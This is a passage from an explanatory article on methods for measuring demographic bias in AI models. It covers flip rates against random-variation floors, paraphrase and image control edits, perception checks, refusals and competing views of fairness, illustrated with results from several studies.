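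expected flip rate = *p*₀(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₀)*p*₁

Two runs of the original differ with probability 2*p*₀(1 − *p*₀), and two runs of the edited version with probability 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁). These are the two instability floors. Rearranging the first equation gives

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Because the formula squares the effect, an edit that shifts the probability of "yes" by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the flip rate.

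Suppose an agent sends a patient to intensive care 50 percent of the time when the notes describe a man and 60 percent of the time when they describe a woman. In 1,000 pairs of notes, one describing a man and the other a woman, about 300 decisions would change from no to yes and 200 from yes to no, a flip rate of 50 percent. Running the man's notes twice would also give a flip rate of 50 percent. An evaluator who took a flip rate no higher than this floor as evidence of fairness would pass the agent, even though it sends about 100 more women than men to intensive care.

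Evaluators can distinguish an effect of the edit from chance by counting the flips in each direction. If the edit had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 300 to 200 would almost never occur by chance. The researchers recommend McNemar's test, which makes this comparison. The test can miss effects that cancel out, for instance if the agent favours women in heart cases and men in injury cases. To find those, an evaluator has to run both versions of each case many times.

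The evaluator also needs to measure the floor, the flip rate when the same input is run twice, for both the original and the edited input. If an edit raises the probability of "yes" from 70 to 80 percent, the floors are 42 and 32 percent, and the expected flip rate between the two versions is 38 percent. An evaluator who measured only the original's floor would find fewer flips than expected from randomness alone, even though the edit had a real effect.

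In a small pilot in the same study, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. A second run with the original description changed 5, though these may not all be random because the researchers had accidentally reworded one step of the reference prompt. Without the second run, the 6 changes could easily have been mistaken for bias.

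Evaluators can reduce randomness by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word at each step. At that setting, three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer gave identical answers every time, and the fourth model's floor fell from 23.8 to 2.7 percent. A model they accessed through an outside company's service still gave differing answers in 2.3 percent of comparisons.

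However, if the public version of a model samples its answers at random, it behaves differently from the same model at temperature zero. At temperature zero, an edit that raises the probability of "yes" from 49 to 51 percent changes a one-word answer, but an edit that raises it from 51 to 99 percent doesn't. In the sampled version, the second edit would change the answers people get far more often.

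### Whether any edit would have done the same

A model that always gives the same answer to the same question can still change its answer when the wording changes slightly. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested for this with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. They swapped the patient's gender in each question and, separately, paraphrased one sentence of the original, changing about as much text as the gender swap did. They tested two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with both edits.

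| Model | Flip rate after gender swap | Flip rate after paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points |

The smaller model's flip rate was twice the larger model's under gender swaps and more than twice under paraphrasing. The 0.8-point difference between the smaller model's two rates could easily be chance, and only the larger model showed a statistically detectable effect of gender beyond paraphrasing. The models' differences between the two rates are too similar to show which model responds more to gender, but general sensitivity to edits clearly accounts for most of the gap in their gender-swap flip rates. It may also account for much of the gap between small and commercial models in the résumé test described earlier, which had no paraphrase control.

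The 0.8-point difference doesn't prove that gender has no effect on the smaller model's answers. On a yes-or-no question, a 9-point shift in the probability of an answer would add only about 0.8 points to the flip rate, assuming the two edits otherwise disturb the answers equally.

Yang and colleagues then re-examined an earlier study, which had reported that medical advice from language models depends on the patient's gender and style of writing. They used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care, and two Llama models. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the writing more hesitant, or made it more colourful. They compared each edit with paraphrases of matching size, using five measures of change for every combination of question, model and edit, for a total of 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only 5 showed an effect beyond paraphrasing.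 All 5 involved colourful writing and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the output more than random variation did. But in 12 of those 14, its effect was not clearly larger than that of a paraphrase, which rerunning the original inputs alone would not have shown.

The control edit also has to match the demographic edit in size. The smaller Llama model flipped 6 percent of its answers about whether patients could manage at home when paraphrases changed 5 percent of the text, and 14 percent when they changed 60 percent. Using a complete rewrite as the control would therefore hide a real effect of a two-word gender swap. If the demographic edit rewrote the whole text, a two-word control would make the effect of the rewriting look like an effect of demographics.

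The researchers ran two checks to see whether the paraphrase test was too strict to find anything. In the first, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed 87 and 96 percent of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. The second, harder check used 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. When the researchers changed a biography to describe a woman, the log-odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" fell by about 0.5, which would lower a probability of 50 percent to about 38 percent.

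Few biographies were evenly balanced, though. The standard deviation of the log-odds across biographies was 15 to 20 units, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer. Gender swaps flipped answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The paraphrase comparison can therefore detect a real gender effect, but an evaluator who looked only at flips might have dismissed the effect as negligible.

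On 70 scenarios about high-stakes decisions, demographic edits shifted the log-odds by as much as 1 unit, twice the effect in the biographies, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons clearly exceeded the effect of paraphrasing. With so few scenarios, a moderate demographic effect is hard to distinguish from general sensitivity to wording. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, for example by making a patient sound less reliable, which makes the test stricter than it should be. A demographic effect may therefore exist even when the evaluator cannot distinguish it from the effect of ordinary rewording.

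### Control edits for images

*Instability Floors* and *Compared to What?* tested only text. For images, the closest equivalent of a paraphrase is probably to replace the person with someone else from the same group. If the demographic edit replaces a white man with a Black man, the control edit could replace him with a different white man of about the same age, using the same editor and instructions. The control would alter the same part of the picture and leave similar traces of editing. The photo-location benchmark of Niccoli and colleagues doesn't allow this comparison because it has only one picture of each scene for every combination of race, gender and clothing.

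Simpler changes can show how fragile a model is. Chen and colleagues edited faces in photographs and asked models to guess salary and education. When they also flipped the pictures left to right, the education answer stayed the same for 91.2 percent of pictures and the salary answer for 81.8 percent, so nearly one salary guess in five changed for a reason unrelated to race or gender. Flipping the pictures did not detectably change the differences between groups.

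The right control depends on the question. Mirroring the picture is harmless when the question is about salary but not when it is about location, because it reverses shop signs and puts traffic on the wrong side of the road. The control should also change about as much of the picture as the demographic edit does, and in the same place. In the face-editing study, pixels inside the face changed about six times as much on average as pixels outside it, so darkening the whole picture would be a poor match.

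Image controls have also exposed a problem in gender benchmarks built from unedited photographs, where the rest of the picture helps predict a person's gender. For *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV 2025, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues trained classifiers to guess gender without seeing the person. The classifiers were right 71 to 81 percent of the time from a list of the objects in the picture, depending on the benchmark, and 58 to 66 percent of the time from the background alone, with the person blacked out. Objects and backgrounds are "spurious features" here because they correlate with gender in the photographs but are not gender.

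The researchers then altered these features and measured bias again. For models that answer questions, the bias score was the difference between men and women in how often the model answered "yes" to questions such as "Is this person selfish?" Blacking out 10 percent of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 20 percent on average. Among mild edits, the largest effect came from lightly blurring the background, which changed another model's score by 175 percent. A change of more than 100 percent means the score either more than doubled or reversed direction. Masking objects also changed the ranking of models, moving Qwen2-VL from the least biased to the second most biased on one benchmark.

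Changing the brightness usually changed the bias score by less than 10 percent. Lighting was also the feature least related to gender, so the models were probably not just reacting to any change in the picture. But the edits differed in size, and some of the largest percentage changes may come from small original scores. Hirota and colleagues excluded scores very close to zero for this reason. They recommend that evaluators report a model's bias score together with how much it changes under such edits.

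Editing only the person largely avoids this problem, but it can return if the image editor adds clothes or objects that it associates with the new group. The scene can also affect how strongly a model responds to the person, so a result from a few backgrounds may not hold for others.

### What else the edit changed

An inserted person hides part of the scene, and an image generator rarely reproduces the rest exactly. Niccoli and colleagues compared their original and edited backgrounds outside the area covered by the person and found an average similarity of 0.68 on a standard index where 1 means identical. To find out how much this mattered, they ran a masking experiment with GeoCLIP, whose continent-level accuracy fell by 26.6 points when a person appeared.

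The researchers first used software to trace the inserted person in each of the 9,212 edited pictures. They blacked out that area in both the edited picture and the original, so that both were missing the same part of the scene. In a separate test, they left the person visible but blurred the face. Putting the results in order gives a rough breakdown of the loss.

| Picture given to GeoCLIP | Accuracy | Further loss | Likely source of the loss |
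|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 81.9% | | |
| Original scene with a person-shaped area blacked out | 73.4% | 8.5 points | Hidden scenery |
| Edited scene with the person blacked out | 72.7% | 0.7 points | Changes to the background |
| Edited scene with the face blurred | 63.7% | 9.0 points | Body, clothing and other non-facial cues |
| Edited scene with the person fully visible | 55.3% | 8.4 points | The face |

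The first two losses have nothing to do with demographics and make up about a third of the total. Their sizes depend on how the researchers covered the person. With grey instead of black, hidden scenery accounts for 8.3 points and background changes for 1.9. With heavy blurring, the figures are 5.2 and 5.8. Blurring leaves some of the person's colours in the edited picture, so part of that 5.8 may be a response to skin or clothing rather than to the background. A solid black silhouette may instead confuse the model because its shape is so unusual. Niccoli and colleagues call the breakdown "diagnostic rather than a formal causal factorization".

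They attribute the other two-thirds of the loss, 17.4 points, to the person's demographic features. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the original scenes had nobody in the foreground, so the loss includes the effect of adding any visible person.

The results for individual groups are better evidence of a demographic effect. Blurring the face restored only 1.7 points of accuracy when the inserted person was white, but between 7.9 and 11.7 points for the other six groups. If GeoCLIP were responding only to the presence of a face, blurring should have helped about equally for every group.

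Even without instructions about clothing, the generator may have dressed people in clothes associated with their race. When the researchers asked for such clothes, GeoCLIP's accuracy fell by a further 15.5 points for Black people and 10.6 for East Asian people, but by only 1.6 for white people. Whether clothing is part of the demographic edit or a side effect depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. An evaluator testing how a model responds to signs of culture should include changes in clothing, but they would confound a test of how it responds to faces. The editing instructions also asked the generator to make each person "pretty", which could have changed different groups in different ways.

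Niccoli and colleagues ran the masking experiment only on GeoCLIP, so the breakdown may not apply to their other models. GLM-4.1V's continent-level accuracy fell by 13.6 points. If hidden scenery accounted for 8.5 of those points, as it did for GeoCLIP, more than 60 percent of the drop would be unrelated to the person's appearance. But models may rely on different parts of the scene, so GeoCLIP's figure can't safely be subtracted from every model's gap. Comparing the models fairly would require masking tests on each of them.

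### Trying a different editor

Image editors differ in the unintended changes they make, and any one of them might smooth the skin of one group or make another look older. Chen and colleagues made their main set of pictures with a Google image editor, then remade a quarter of it with one from OpenAI. They used 12 photographs, each edited to show ten combinations of race and gender, and asked three models the same salary and education questions.

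Chen and colleagues compared how unevenly answers were distributed across groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using a different editor changed these scores by an average of 0.04 to 0.07, depending on the model and question. They describe this as comparatively stable. But most of the scores in their main results were below 0.06 on the same scale, so changing the editor could shift a score by about as much as the disparity being measured. The smaller sample probably explains some of the change.

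The direction of the gender gap was less reliable. For three of the six combinations of model and question, the two editors agreed in only half of the occupations on whether men or women received higher estimates. This check used only two original photographs per occupation, so a small gap could easily reverse by chance. Even so, results from one editor are weak evidence that a model favours men or women in a particular occupation.

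Changing only the face can also create a mismatch, such as a woman's face on a body and in clothes that look like a man's. The gender gap was about a third larger in mismatched pictures than in pictures where the face still matched the gender of the person originally photographed. The gap remained in the matched pictures, so the mismatch did not cause all of it, but may have exaggerated it.

The editor also changed some facial expressions, which could affect a model's answer about whom a user would feel comfortable approaching. In about 12 percent of the pictures, the expression differed from the one in most versions of the same photograph. When Chen and colleagues removed those pictures, the ranking of groups stayed nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.94).

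### Choosing what to compare

When the original photograph is used as the reference, it often differs from the edited versions in more than the demographic attribute. In the photo-location test, the original has no person in the foreground. In other tests, the person in the original may help the model answer. For example, a photograph of Azerbaijani clothing is likely to show an Azerbaijani person wearing it, so changing that person's apparent race also removes a clue.

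The choice of reference can greatly change the result. In the cultural test described earlier, each of the four edits lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on Azerbaijani clothing by at least 50 points compared with the unedited images, but accuracy differed by at most 8 points among the edited versions. The smaller difference is a better estimate of how much the person's apparent group affects accuracy across the four groups, because the larger drop may include the loss of a helpful clue or damage from the editing.

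Chen and colleagues compare only edited versions and leave out the original photographs, so every image compared contains a person and has passed through the same editor. The photo-location results allow a similar comparison. Inserting a white person moved 17.6 percent of GeoCLIP's initially correct predictions out of the right region. The figure was between 28.0 and 38.4 percent for the other groups and highest for Black people. All groups were tested on the same initially correct predictions, so differences in the starting set can't explain the contrast.

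Comparing edited versions can't show an effect that is the same for every group, such as a model becoming less accurate whenever a person appears. It also doesn't remove side effects that differ between groups, such as changes in clothing. The floor effect can also return if editing has already removed most of the model's accuracy, as it did for Img2Loc at city level.

Comparing more versions also widens the spread of scores expected by chance. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested language models with written profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, changing only the name to suggest one of six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they reported that the spread of scores across the six versions was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same version, and they took this as evidence of substantial disparity. With normally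 distributed noise and no demographic effect, the spread of six scores would already be 2.25 times the difference between two.

The same error affects flip rates. If a model randomly answers "yes" 10 percent of the time, two runs will disagree 18 percent of the time, but six runs will include at least one disagreement 47 percent of the time. With 28 versions, as in the photo-location benchmark, the figure would be 95 percent. An evaluator who counts how often any version gets a different answer should therefore compare the result with an equal number of runs of a single version. Even then, dividing by the noise is unreliable when a model gives nearly identical answers on every run, because the divisor is close to zero.

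Another approach is to shuffle the group labels at random within each set of versions and recalculate each group's average score. If the real averages differ more than the shuffled ones usually do, the labels are related to the scores. Morla and colleagues found this in four hiring tests, even though the spread of scores was no wider than noise would produce. Names suggesting white men received the lowest average score in all four. The effect was small, between 0.16 and 0.31 standard deviations of the random variation between runs, and was detectable only because it went in the same direction across many profiles.

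## Whether the model noticed the edit and could do the task

A model that gives the same answer before and after a demographic edit may have recognized the person's new race or gender and ignored it, or it may have failed to see the change. The flip rate is near zero either way, but a model that can't see the change may start treating people differently once its vision improves.

Suppose Model C notices the new face in 20 percent of edited photographs and changes its answer in 30 percent of the cases it notices. Model D notices 95 percent of the new faces and changes its answer in 6 percent of those cases. If we ignore random variation,

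flip rate = share of edits noticed × share of noticed edits that change the answer

so both models have a flip rate of about 6 percent. Now give both models sharper photographs, in which they notice every new face. Model D's flip rate stays at about 6 percent. Model C's rises to 30 percent, provided it responds to the newly visible faces as it did to the others.

### Asking the model what it sees

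A perception check can tell these two models apart. It is a separate question that tests whether the model can see the edited attribute. Rezaei and colleagues included one in Melange, the October 2026 benchmark described earlier, which accepts only "unknown" as a fair answer. Each scene in Melange shows two people who differ in an attribute such as age, race or apparent wealth.

Melange has 126,400 images of 12,640 scenarios. The researchers tested 23 models on the images and on written versions that named each person's group. Every model answered "unknown" less often with the images than with the written versions. The drop averaged 29 percentage points and ranged from 10 to more than 50. Adding a neutral description of the scene to the image raised the rate of "unknown" answers by only about 5 points on average, so missing background information explains little of the difference.

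Poor vision could distort this comparison, since a model that can't make out the people might answer "unknown" or pick someone at random. The researchers therefore asked seven of the models which person had the attribute, with questions such as "Which person looks wealthier?", and required them to choose left or right. Each scene appeared twice, with a different person as the correct answer each time, so a model that always answered "left" would score 50 percent.

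| Model | Identified the attribute | Answered "unknown" to the bias question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93.1% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.8% | 65.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 91.1% | 64.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 92.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 90.5% | 15.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 92.6% | 8.0% |

Accuracy was 92 to 95 percent on a differently worded check that asked whether the scene contained a person with the attribute. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B identified the attributes about equally well, yet one almost never answered "unknown" and the other usually did. Counting only the scenes where a model had identified the attribute changed its rate of "unknown" answers by at most about 1 point.

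For these seven models, the check rules out poor vision as the main reason a model answered "unknown" rarely or often. But asking who looks wealthier directs the model to signs of wealth, so the check doesn't show that the model detected the attribute while answering the bias question. The biased answers are better evidence on that point. When the 23 models picked a person from an image, they picked the one who fitted the stereotype about 73 percent of the time. Models that couldn't detect the attribute would have done so about half the time.

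Accuracy on a question with two options also overstates how often a model recognizes the attribute, because random guesses are right half the time. If LLaVA-OneVision-7B guessed whenever it didn't recognize the attribute, its accuracy of 92.6 percent means that it recognized the attribute in about 85 percent of scenes. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy was 99.7 percent for gender, 93.8 percent for race and 84.8 percent for religion. Under the same assumption, the figure for religion would mean recognizing it in about 70 percent of scenes. Even that is surprisingly high, since faces don't reveal religion. Rezaei and colleagues infer that the image generator added visible markers, such as clothing or headwear.

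In a test with edited pairs, an evaluator can ask the perception question about both versions and count the edit as noticed only if the model identifies the person's group correctly in each. The flip rate on the pairs with noticed edits estimates what the flip rate would be if the model noticed every edit.

### Bias where the model recognizes the group

If a model has to recognize a group before it can treat that group differently, bias should be stronger where recognition succeeds. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, looked for this pattern in text alone. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o about 5,600 argumentative essays by US school students. In separate sessions, the model guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether English was the writer's first language, and scored the essay from 1 to 6.

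The researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with those of trained human raters. When GPT-4o correctly inferred the student's language background, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When it guessed wrong or answered "uncertain", its average error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers. They found no such pattern for gender, which GPT-4o guessed for only 8 percent of essays.

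The result fits the idea that recognition makes bias possible, but other explanations fit too. The researchers did not edit the essays, so the ones GPT-4o classified correctly may differ from the rest in other ways. For instance, unusual grammar could reveal that a writer is not a native speaker and also make the essay harder to score. GPT-4o classified and scored the essays in separate sessions, so its stated guess could not influence the score, but it is unclear whether it made the same inference while scoring.

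The study also shows how a perception check can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. GPT-4o's guesses about language background were right 82 percent of the time on average, but about 90 percent of the writers were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been more accurate. GPT-4o did better than that on only one of the six essay topics, the one with by far the most non-native writers. On that topic it was right 86 percent of the time, while always answering "native" would have been right 75 percent of the time. Evaluators should therefore use equal numbers from each group or report accuracy for each group separately.

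### Right answers from memory

Testing only models with high original accuracy avoids the floor effect, but a model can also score well while making little use of the picture. Suppose an evaluator asks what a doctor in a photograph has around her neck, and the model answers "a stethoscope" because doctors usually have one. After the evaluator edits the doctor's apparent race, the model gives the same answer, which is still correct. The model has high accuracy and no gap between the original and edited pictures, but it may never have used the part of the picture the question was about.

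An edit that changes the right answer, such as replacing the stethoscope with a camera, can expose this. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) first showed five models ordinary pictures of familiar things, such as a puma, an Adidas shoe and a national flag. The models identified everything and always gave the right number of legs, stripes or stars. The researchers then edited the pictures to change those numbers, for example by giving the puma a fifth leg.

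On yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models' accuracy fell from 100 to about 25 percent, half the rate expected from guessing. When the models had to give a number or judge an optical illusion, they were right 17 percent of the time, and about three-quarters of their answers matched the familiar version. This suggests that the models had given many of their original answers from memory.

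More recent models still make the same mistake. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of images in which an edit changed a small count, such as the number of ears on a rabbit from two to four. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Groups of 25 people also saw each image for a few seconds, and the researchers took the majority answer.

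*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider range of edits, including missing object parts, altered logos and mismatched regions in brain scans. It calls the question about the unedited image an "answerability check". Its prompts remind the model of what is usually true before asking what the picture shows, which makes the test harder than ordinary use.

| Test | Accuracy on unedited images | Accuracy after an edit that changed the answer |
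|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, yes-or-no questions, average of 5 models | 100% | 25.1% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| The same test, Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| The same test, people | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |

The human results show that people could easily read the edited images in CounterCount. The models also seem to have answered from memory, because 77 percent of their wrong answers gave the usual number, compared with about a third expected from random choices among the three wrong options. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on unedited images, but after the edits it did worse than Gemma-4-31B, an openly available model that scored 64.6 percent. Accuracy on unedited images was therefore a poor guide to which model was using the picture.

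Models may also have information that they don't use. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision components, and it counted legs with 95 percent accuracy, though the full models almost always got the same task wrong. When Alzahrani and colleagues made 14 open models pay more attention to the parts they were supposed to count, accuracy rose by 3.3 points. Telling all 16 models that some images had unrealistic counts raised accuracy by 4.3 points. A model that passes a perception check may therefore still not use the same information when it answers another question.

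The floor effect applies to answer-changing edits too. Of the eight models Sun and colleagues tested, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell the least, by 21 percentage points, but it also started lowest, at 61 percent. It lost about 35 percent of its original accuracy, similar to Claude Sonnet 4 (34 percent) and GPT-5 (40 percent).

Sun and colleagues also distinguish wrong answers that match what is usually true from unclear or noncommittal answers. This matters when evaluators test a remedy, because a measure of bias alone can show an improvement while accuracy falls. Giving InternVL3.5-38B a close-up of the relevant area reduced its familiar wrong answers by 2.8 points, but unclear answers rose by 8.5 points and accuracy fell by 5.7 points.

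For a demographic test, an evaluator could ask each question about the unedited picture and again after changing the detail that determines the answer. If a model gets both right, it probably uses that detail, and giving the same answer after a demographic edit is then stronger evidence of fairness.

### Judgments with no correct answer

Evaluators need to know whether a model can read the pictures and follow the instructions, even when a question has no correct answer, such as which of two people earns more. A model that can do neither may show no preference between groups.

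One substitute for original accuracy is accuracy on related questions that do have known answers. Chen and colleagues' face-editing study used photographs of people in six occupations, including cooks, nurses and lawyers, so an evaluator could ask the model which occupation a photograph shows. For comparisons between two pictures, the evaluator could ask which person is wearing glasses, with the same layout and the same "A" or "B" answers. Success would show that the model can handle the pictures and the format, but not that its guesses about income mean anything.

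Researchers have to put the questions to the same models they test for bias. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o identify race and gender in some of their edited pictures, and it got both right 97.9 percent of the time. That is good evidence that the edits were visible, but GPT-4o was not one of the five models in the bias tests, so its result doesn't show whether those five could detect the edits.

When asked to choose a salary bracket, DeepSeek-VL2 often gave the same answer whatever the picture, and on this question it had the lowest disparity score of the five models for every racial group. Chen and colleagues considered its average pay gaps uninformative and left them out. A few questions with known answers could have shown whether the model could not read the pictures or could read them but gave the same salary anyway.

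### Swapping the order of two pictures

A model's consistency can also be used in place of accuracy. Chen and colleagues asked models to choose between two faces and showed each pair twice, swapping the positions of the pictures the second time. They kept a comparison only if the model gave a valid answer and picked the same face both times. This removes answers that depend on which picture comes first.

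| Question | Comparisons discarded |
|---|---|
| Who seems better educated? | 9.4% |
| Who appears to earn more? | 13.4% |
| Whom would the user feel more comfortable approaching? (perceived safety) | 35.0% |
| All three | 19.2% |

The models rarely contradicted themselves. Of the 6,480 comparisons, 19 percent were discarded, but 87 percent of those discards were refusals. Only about 158 comparisons, or 2.4 percent, were discarded because the model picked different faces in its two answers. A model choosing at random would pick different faces half the time, so random choices can account for only about 6 percent of the comparisons that received two valid answers.

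That average could still include a weak model, because Chen and colleagues report discard rates by question, not by model. If the four models in this part of the study contributed equally, one could have guessed on nearly a quarter of its comparisons while the other three never guessed.

The filter's effect on the results also depends on how a weak model answers. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of white and Black faces, and it consistently prefers the white face in 20 pairs and has no preference in the other 80.

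| What the model does when it has no preference | Comparisons kept | White face preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 60 | 67% |
| Always chooses the first picture | 20 | 100% |

Without the filter, the white face would win 60 percent of the time in both cases. Discarding inconsistent answers therefore exaggerates the preference, especially in a model that favours the first picture. But a model that chooses at random in all 100 pairs looks fair, because the 50 or so comparisons that remain show no preference. Reporting how many comparisons remain for each model, next to its preferences, would warn readers in all of these cases.

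Even perfect agreement is weak evidence that a model can do the task. A model that always picks the brighter photograph passes every swap, and only a control edit or a question with a known answer would reveal the problem. Agreement across repeated runs is weak evidence too. Vo and colleagues repeated each of their experiments five times, and the models' average accuracy on the altered pictures varied by less than 1 point, though most of the answers were wrong.

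### Refusals

Refusals can also make a model look consistent, since refusing everything is one more way of giving a constant answer.

When a model refuses some of the inputs, the result depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a model sees 100 pairs, each made up of an original input and its edited version. It refuses both versions in 60 pairs and only one version in another 10. It answers both versions in the remaining 30 and changes its answer in 9 of them.

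| How the evaluator treats refusals | Changes counted | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out every pair with a refusal | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Treats a refusal as one more possible answer | 19 of 100 | 19% |
| Keeps all pairs but counts only changes between two actual answers | 9 of 100 | 9% |

The 30 percent describes how the model behaves when it answers, while the 9 percent makes the model look stable largely because it answers so rarely. Neither figure includes the 10 pairs in which the model refused only one version. Those pairs may be the clearest sign of unequal treatment if most of the refusals involve the same group.

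Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models*, studied GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, using prompts that assigned it different personas. They use the term "rejection bias" for cases in which a model declines to classify a picture, or gives an incomplete answer, for some personas but not others. An evaluator can make the same comparison when the edit changes the person in the picture, by counting how often the model refuses only the original and how often it refuses only the edited version.

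Refusals are harder to interpret when declining to judge is the right answer, as it always is in Melange. BBQ, the text benchmark behind Melange, also includes versions of its scenarios that supply the facts needed to name a person. A model that says "unknown" in those cases too is failing to answer a question that has an answer. Adding such scenes to Melange, which has none, would separate caution from a habit of never answering.

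Excluding refusals can also make the remaining comparisons unrepresentative. In the face-editing study, the share of comparisons that remained was the same for men and women. It differed by about 4 percent between racial groups overall, but by about 11 percent on the perceived-safety question, where refusals were most common. The preferences reported for that question are therefore based on a sample that excludes a larger share of comparisons for some racial groups than for others.

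## Whether stable but inaccurate answers count as fair

Controls and perception checks can show that a model's answers are stable, but not whether a stable, inaccurate model is fair. People who accept every measurement may still disagree about whether the model is fair, because they want different things from a fair system.

On what might be called the invariance view, a model is fair if changing a person's apparent group doesn't change its answer, and inaccuracy is a separate fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) traces the underlying principle, that like cases should be treated alike, to Plato and Aristotle. The best argument for this view is that discrimination is comparative. A doctor who misdiagnoses everyone is a bad doctor, but no race of patients has a complaint that the others lack. Bias and inaccuracy can also need different remedies. In the video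 tests described earlier, ordinary training made LLaVA-Next more accurate but no less sensitive to edits.

On the service view, a model is fair only if it works well for every group. Patients want a correct diagnosis, and knowing that someone of another race would have received the same wrong one is little comfort. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) makes a similar point about discrimination law, where people who sue over exclusion usually want to share in a benefit rather than see it abolished. A natural measure of fairness on this view is accuracy for the worst-served group, which *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) connects to the principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible.

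A model that gives everyone the same answer can also harm one group more than another. Suppose a screening model labels everyone healthy, and a cancer affects 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another. Among 10,000 people from each group, the model misses 200 cancers in the first and 100 in the second. A test with edited inputs wouldn't reveal this, because both versions of each patient's input get the same answer.

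On the two-number view, stability and accuracy must be read together, because a model that never changes its answer may be useless and an accurate model may still base some answers on race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining the two concerns by requiring equal benefits across groups, provided no group ends up worse off than it would have been without the requirement.

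### Three models to judge

Suppose a test shows each patient once as a member of group X and once as a member of group Y, and the correct diagnosis is the same both times.

A model that always answers "no cancer" passes on the invariance view. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that such a model is right more than 99 percent of the time if the cancer affects fewer than 1 percent of people. Judging the model on the service view therefore requires a better measure than accuracy, such as recall, the share of people with cancer whom the model identifies. This model's recall is zero for both groups. On the two-number view, it shows no sign of discrimination but doesn't help patients in either group.

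Another model is right 95 percent of the time for X and 90 percent for Y. Its answers must therefore differ on at least 5 percent of pairs, so it fails a strict test of invariance. On the service view, it passes if 90 percent is good enough for the purpose. But it makes twice as many errors for Y as for X. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) argues for comparing error rates as a ratio, because a difference in points can hide disproportionate harm when errors are rare. On the two-number view, the model is useful but biased against Y.

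This model's errors on Y might be defensible if Y's cases are harder. Than proves that when some of a group's errors are unavoidable, equalizing error rates lowers overall accuracy. If no model could exceed 90 percent accuracy for Y, equality would require an overall error rate of at least 10 percent, which the model could reach only by making more mistakes about X. This defence is reasonable when X and Y are different people. It is much weaker for edited pairs, which show the same case twice, unless the edit hides evidence, as it might if a rash is harder to see on darker skin.

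The last model is right 60 percent of the time for both groups. Its flip rate could be anything from zero to 80 percent, so equal accuracy doesn't show that it is invariant. If its answers are stable, it is fairer than the 95–90 model on the invariance view. It is far worse on the service view, because replacing the 95–90 model with it would add 35 errors per 100 patients in X and 30 in Y to remove a difference of 5 errors per 100. On the two-number view, the verdict also depends on the chance level, since 60 percent is poor for a yes-or-no question but could be impressive with a hundred possible diagnoses.

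### Equality by making things worse

Choosing the 60–60 model because it has no gap would be levelling down, which means reaching equality by making results worse for some people and better for no one. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Its developers first reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes some false alarms. When they can't go further without too many false alarms, they can still close the remaining gap by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. This leaves more white patients with undiagnosed cancer and doesn't help any Black patients.

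Software can equalize two groups' rates partly by lowering one of them, without anyone intending it. Equal rates can be high or low, so a developer usually looks for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality requirement. Changing the cases the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such cases. The most accurate solution is therefore often to raise one group's rate and lower the other's until they are equal.

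Mittelstadt and colleagues found levelling down when they ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a toolkit for making classifiers fairer, on a standard set of census data. They tried three equality requirements, and each time the toolkit raised the rate for the disadvantaged group and lowered it for the advantaged one. They avoided this by requiring a minimum rate for every group instead, which let women's rate of favourable decisions rise to match men's without lowering men's. This usually reduces overall accuracy more than moving both groups' rates toward each other.

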